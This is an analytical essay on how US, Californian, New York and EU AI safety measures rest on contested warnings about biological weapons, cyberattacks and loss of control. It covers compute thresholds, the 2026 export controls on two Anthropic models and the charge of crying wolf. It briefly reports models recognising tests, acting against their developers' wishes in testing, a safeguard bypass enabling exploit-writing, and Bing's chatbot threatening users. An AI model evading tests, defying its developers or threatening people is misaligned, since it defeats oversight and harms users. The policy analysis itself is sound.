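Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that a catastrophe of this kind is unlikely because the company's models probably cannot do much harm in secret, a severe and general fault in their aims would probably have shown up in testing, and monitoring would probably limit the damage from narrower faults. The report also lists ways this could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. In September, after incidents in testing, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the assessed risk from very low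 to low.

Experts also disagree about how soon models could do AI research without people, which matters because the models might then improve faster than anyone could check them. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In a section of his review headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here", Mowshowitz is much less satisfied with Anthropic's own statements on the subject.

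### Which premises have held up

The premise that has lost the most support is that the chatbots of 2023 had already put biological weapons within reach of ordinary people. It depended on a study with no comparison group, and the first studies with one did not confirm it.

Amodei's forecast has held up better, but only partly. By July 2026, when the period he named ended, models could supply a great deal of expert biological knowledge, and his company believed they could help a well-resourced group. Nobody has shown that they enable a novice to succeed in the laboratory. The best trial found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a useful effect, and the models it tested are out of date.

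The premise that AI would become good at cyberattacks has gained the most supporting evidence. Experts warned about loss of control before they had much evidence. They now have evidence that models sometimes act against their developers' wishes in tests, but still none that a model could escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

All three threat models are therefore contested, but none has been discredited. Research eventually eased fears about saccharin and gene splicing, but it has not eased fears about AI to a comparable degree, and the question arises again with each new generation of AI models.

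## How far AI laws depend on contested threat models

Most AI safety laws cite more than one of the three contested warnings, about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they would still have a justification if one warning turned out to be wrong. But the two measures that the US government adopted in June 2026 rest almost entirely on the warning about cyberattacks.

### The main measures

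| Measure | Legal form | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Presidential order | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ on mainly biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | California bill | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | California statute | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
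| RAISE Act | New York statute | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | EU regulation | Basic duties for most such models; extra duties normally above 10²⁵ operations | Applies since August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Presidential order | Result of a classified test of cyber ability | In force; details unpublished |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Letter from the Commerce Department | Officials' judgement about those models | Imposed on 12 June 2026 and lifted by 1 July |

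An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and the thresholds count all the operations a developer uses to train a model.

President Biden's 2023 AI order addressed a broad range of concerns, including privacy, discrimination and disruption to jobs, according to AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an archive of AI laws. The order's rules for the largest models were narrower. Developers had to give the government their safety test results, and the order defined dangerous models by their ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or evade human control.

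California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. All developers above the compute threshold must report a serious safety incident within 15 days and may not punish safety staff who report a danger. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not stop anyone from releasing a model. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mentions "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking,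 biological attacks, and loss of control", but also gives public trust, accountability and competition as reasons for transparency.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows SB 53. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the main differences are that developers get only 72 hours to report an incident, fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, and a new state office can write further rules. Large developers will pay that office's running costs.

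The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risk includes serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these rules from August 2026.

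### The American measures of June 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office and resisted new rules for more than a year. Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI then announced GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both systems were unusually good at cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*, these developments changed the administration's approach.

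Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber ability to decide which models qualify. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

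Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its two most advanced models. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not block foreign users alone at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

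The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also present in other models (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026)). On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It soon withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)).

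### Removing one threat model at a time

Suppose researchers discredited one of the three warnings. The table gives the justification each measure would keep.

| Measure | If one warning fails | If all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Two warnings and its broader aims | Privacy, discrimination and jobs, but little reason to collect safety tests |
| SB 1047 | Two warnings | Almost nothing |
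| SB 53 and RAISE | Two warnings and transparency | Basic information about each model |
| EU AI Act | Two warnings, copyright and fundamental rights | Most of its duties, with weaker support for some |
| Executive Order 14409, pre-release access | Everything, unless the warning about cyberattacks fails | Nothing |
| Export controls | The same | Nothing that officials have made public |

SB 53 depends more on its threat model than its stated reasons suggest. Trust and accountability are good reasons to make companies publish information, but most of what the law makes them publish concerns "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime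 without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If no such incident could happen, companies would have almost nothing to report beyond a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

SB 53's definition also excludes the risk from information that people can easily find without AI, which allows for the objection that a chatbot may tell people nothing they couldn't find with a search engine. It counts cyberattacks only if the model acts largely by itself, so a finding that AI gives human hackers little advantage would undermine Executive Order 14409 more than SB 53.

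Publication and incident-reporting requirements are easier to defend on doubtful evidence than restrictions are. A reporting requirement creates some paperwork, but the reports give early warning if the threat model is true and may help show that it is false if it is. The export controls, by contrast, cut off every user of two products for more than two weeks, which was worth doing only if the danger was real and the controls reduced it.

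However, the three warnings are less independent than they look, since they all assume that models will keep getting more capable and that the developer is the right party to regulate. The first assumption has held up well, but the second is weaker because anyone can modify a model once its developer has released the weights (the numbers that determine how it responds).

### Compute thresholds

Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins. For a typical language model,

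operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁶, operations, just over California's threshold.

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations measures the computation used to train a model, which is only loosely related to the model's danger. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computation, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model would be just as dangerous, but SB 53 would not cover it. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. A specialised biological model may be dangerous at a much smaller size, which is why Biden's order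 set a lower threshold for such models. A very large model with no dangerous skills still has to comply.

California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem when they wrote in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. From 1 January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to change the threshold. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself and can also designate a model that falls below it.

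In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that computation is a poor proxy for risk but defend using it in some rules. If a rule only requires developers to register a model, a badly chosen computation threshold creates unnecessary paperwork at worst. A rule that prevents a company from releasing a model needs a much better measure of danger and a careful cost-benefit analysis.

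Executive Order 14409 uses a more direct measure by testing what a model can do. But the test is classified, so outsiders cannot check it, and a developer may not know whether a model qualifies until the government has examined it. SB 53 directs the state to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. A computation threshold meets these conditions well, unlike a secret test, which meets none of them.

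### How much evidence a law should need

Casper and colleagues object to the demand that governments wait for strong evidence before they regulate AI. They distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

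They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed its Bing chatbot after it threatened users in 2023 but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study easily measured harms more than others, and a record of safe operation is weak evidence about a kind of accident that has never happened. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect. One prominent call for "evidence-based" AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed industry ties. Its authors later added a general note that some had other affiliations, without listing them.

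Casper and colleagues propose 15 rules that don't depend on any particular threat model, including registration, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. California's SB 53 has since introduced several, although it requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but not to hire any.

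Casper and colleagues also compare such calls for evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, but this comparison is weaker because industry was right about saccharin. Reporting rules can also lead to stricter ones. They accept this and reply that legislators would then be acting on better information. That is a good answer if someone competent reads the reports, but no reporting law can guarantee that.

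The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more sceptical of policy based on speculative risks. Their book *AI Snake Oil*, in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, calls estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence "not meaningful", because there are "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not commit to policies based on such estimates.

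This is a strong objection to a burdensome restriction that supporters justify with, for instance, a claimed 10% chance of human extinction. It applies best to loss of control, since nothing comparable has happened. It applies less well to biological weapons, because researchers can test some steps separately, as they did in the laboratory trial with novices. It hardly affects incident reporting, which takes little effort and would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities.

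Supporters of a law may not need to agree on the probabilities. In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorised agreement to AI. They argued that people worried about present harms, such as discrimination, and people worried about more powerful future systems could back the same policies without deciding whose concern mattered more.

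SB 53 shows the appeal and limits of this approach. Someone who fears loss of control wants to know when a model deceives its developer, and someone who distrusts large companies wants them to disclose more. But someone concerned mainly about discrimination gets very little from a law about catastrophes and has little reason to defend it.

### What drove the vetoes and repeals

Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, writing to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In his veto message, Newsom said that policy had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, names the same three dangers. He had received an expert report on AI policy by then, so better evidence may have played some part. The larger change was in what the law required, because SB 53 made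 companies describe their precautions, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped a release.

Industry pressure also weakened New York's bill, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Legislators had passed a tougher version in the summer of 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". One change, however, made the law cover more models. The original applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computation to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), and the final version dropped that condition.

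Biden's order was revoked because the government changed. Trump's order describes the earlier rules as "bureaucratic constraints" and does not claim that anyone had refuted the warnings behind them. The largest laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices had not begun when Trump revoked Biden's order.

Cost and competition also shaped Trump's order. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he postponed a signing ceremony in May because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The May draft would have given the government 90 days of access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30.

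New evidence therefore did more to create a rule than to remove one. An administration that disliked AI regulation adopted some after it saw what the new models could do. But other motives may have affected how it treated Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over safeguards on military use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this feud mattered more than the danger of the models. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot rule this out. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to.

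### The charge of crying wolf

Critics often accuse AI safety advocates of raising false alarms, usually citing GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it released a small version first and larger ones later. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes how this departed from the field's habit of sharing its software promptly. An undergraduate tried to reproduce the model before OpenAI had finished releasing it. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full version in November 2019.

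GPT-2 is a poor example of a failed prediction. OpenAI delayed the release because it was worried about misinformation and wanted to find out how serious the problem was, and it did not predict a catastrophe. Defenders of AI safety advocates add that critics rarely cite a specific prediction that has failed. The critics usually cite calls for regulation, but a person can support a precaution while thinking that a disaster is unlikely.

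The critics have better examples. Some advocates proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, although companies had already released more powerful models without disaster. The evidence also did not fully support the claim that the chatbots of 2023 would give many people access to pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

A second defence is that the harm described in a good warning often doesn't happen. If a wolf attack would do a shepherd 100 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, he should respond whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. He should expect as many as 99 false alarms for each real wolf. A warning can also prevent the harm it describes, which makes it look false afterwards.

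Taken too far, this defence would excuse any number of mistaken warnings. The neighbours may also lose less from a wolf than the shepherd does, so they will reasonably stop coming sooner. Forecasts with dates and probabilities reduce the problem, because people can score them. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of disaster on each of ten occasions, and nothing happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that result was 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the forecaster has lost little credibility. If the forecasts had been 50% each time, and right, the chance of no disaster would have been about 0.1%.

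### How fragile the measures are

Evidence against a threat model is unlikely to overturn the state laws in court, because a challenger to ordinary economic regulation has to refute every conceivable reason for it. A company might have a better chance arguing that the duty to publish a safety plan is compelled speech, which courts can review more strictly.

The larger legal risk to the states comes from the federal government. A presidential order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets. The Justice Department has already joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

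Executive Order 14409 is hard to challenge while it remains voluntary, but critics doubt that it is. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both argue that developers now need the government's permission in practice. Just Security points out that a mandatory system would need authority from Congress, which the order does not invoke.

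The export controls had the weakest legal basis. Mayer Brown found no precedent for treating an AI model itself as controlled technology or for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world. The department had also said in three published opinions that remote use of software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Courts normally judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave for it, under the *Chenery* rule. But Congress exempted export controls from most ordinary judicial review, so the department might not have had to defend its reasons in detail.

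A new president can revoke either executive order in a day. State legislatures are less likely to repeal their laws, partly because complying costs the companies little. Major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, although TechNet, an industry group, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

Congress could still override state AI laws such as SB 53 but keep their main duties, or make them stricter, in federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington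 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate proposal that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

How much a measure's reputation suffers depends on how much its supporters claimed. California's legislators wrote only that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, so one study that failed to support that concern would not embarrass them. The federal government acted as if two models were an urgent danger, then reversed itself within three weeks. Both decisions may have been right if Anthropic fixed the problem in between, but the public cannot check whether it did.

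The same secrecy surrounds the voluntary testing scheme. Officials finished its rules in August 2026 and had not published them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Around the start of November they refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Some details of a cyber test have to stay secret because attackers could use them. But if officials block a model and no attack follows, that secrecy will make it hard for them to show that the warning was justified.
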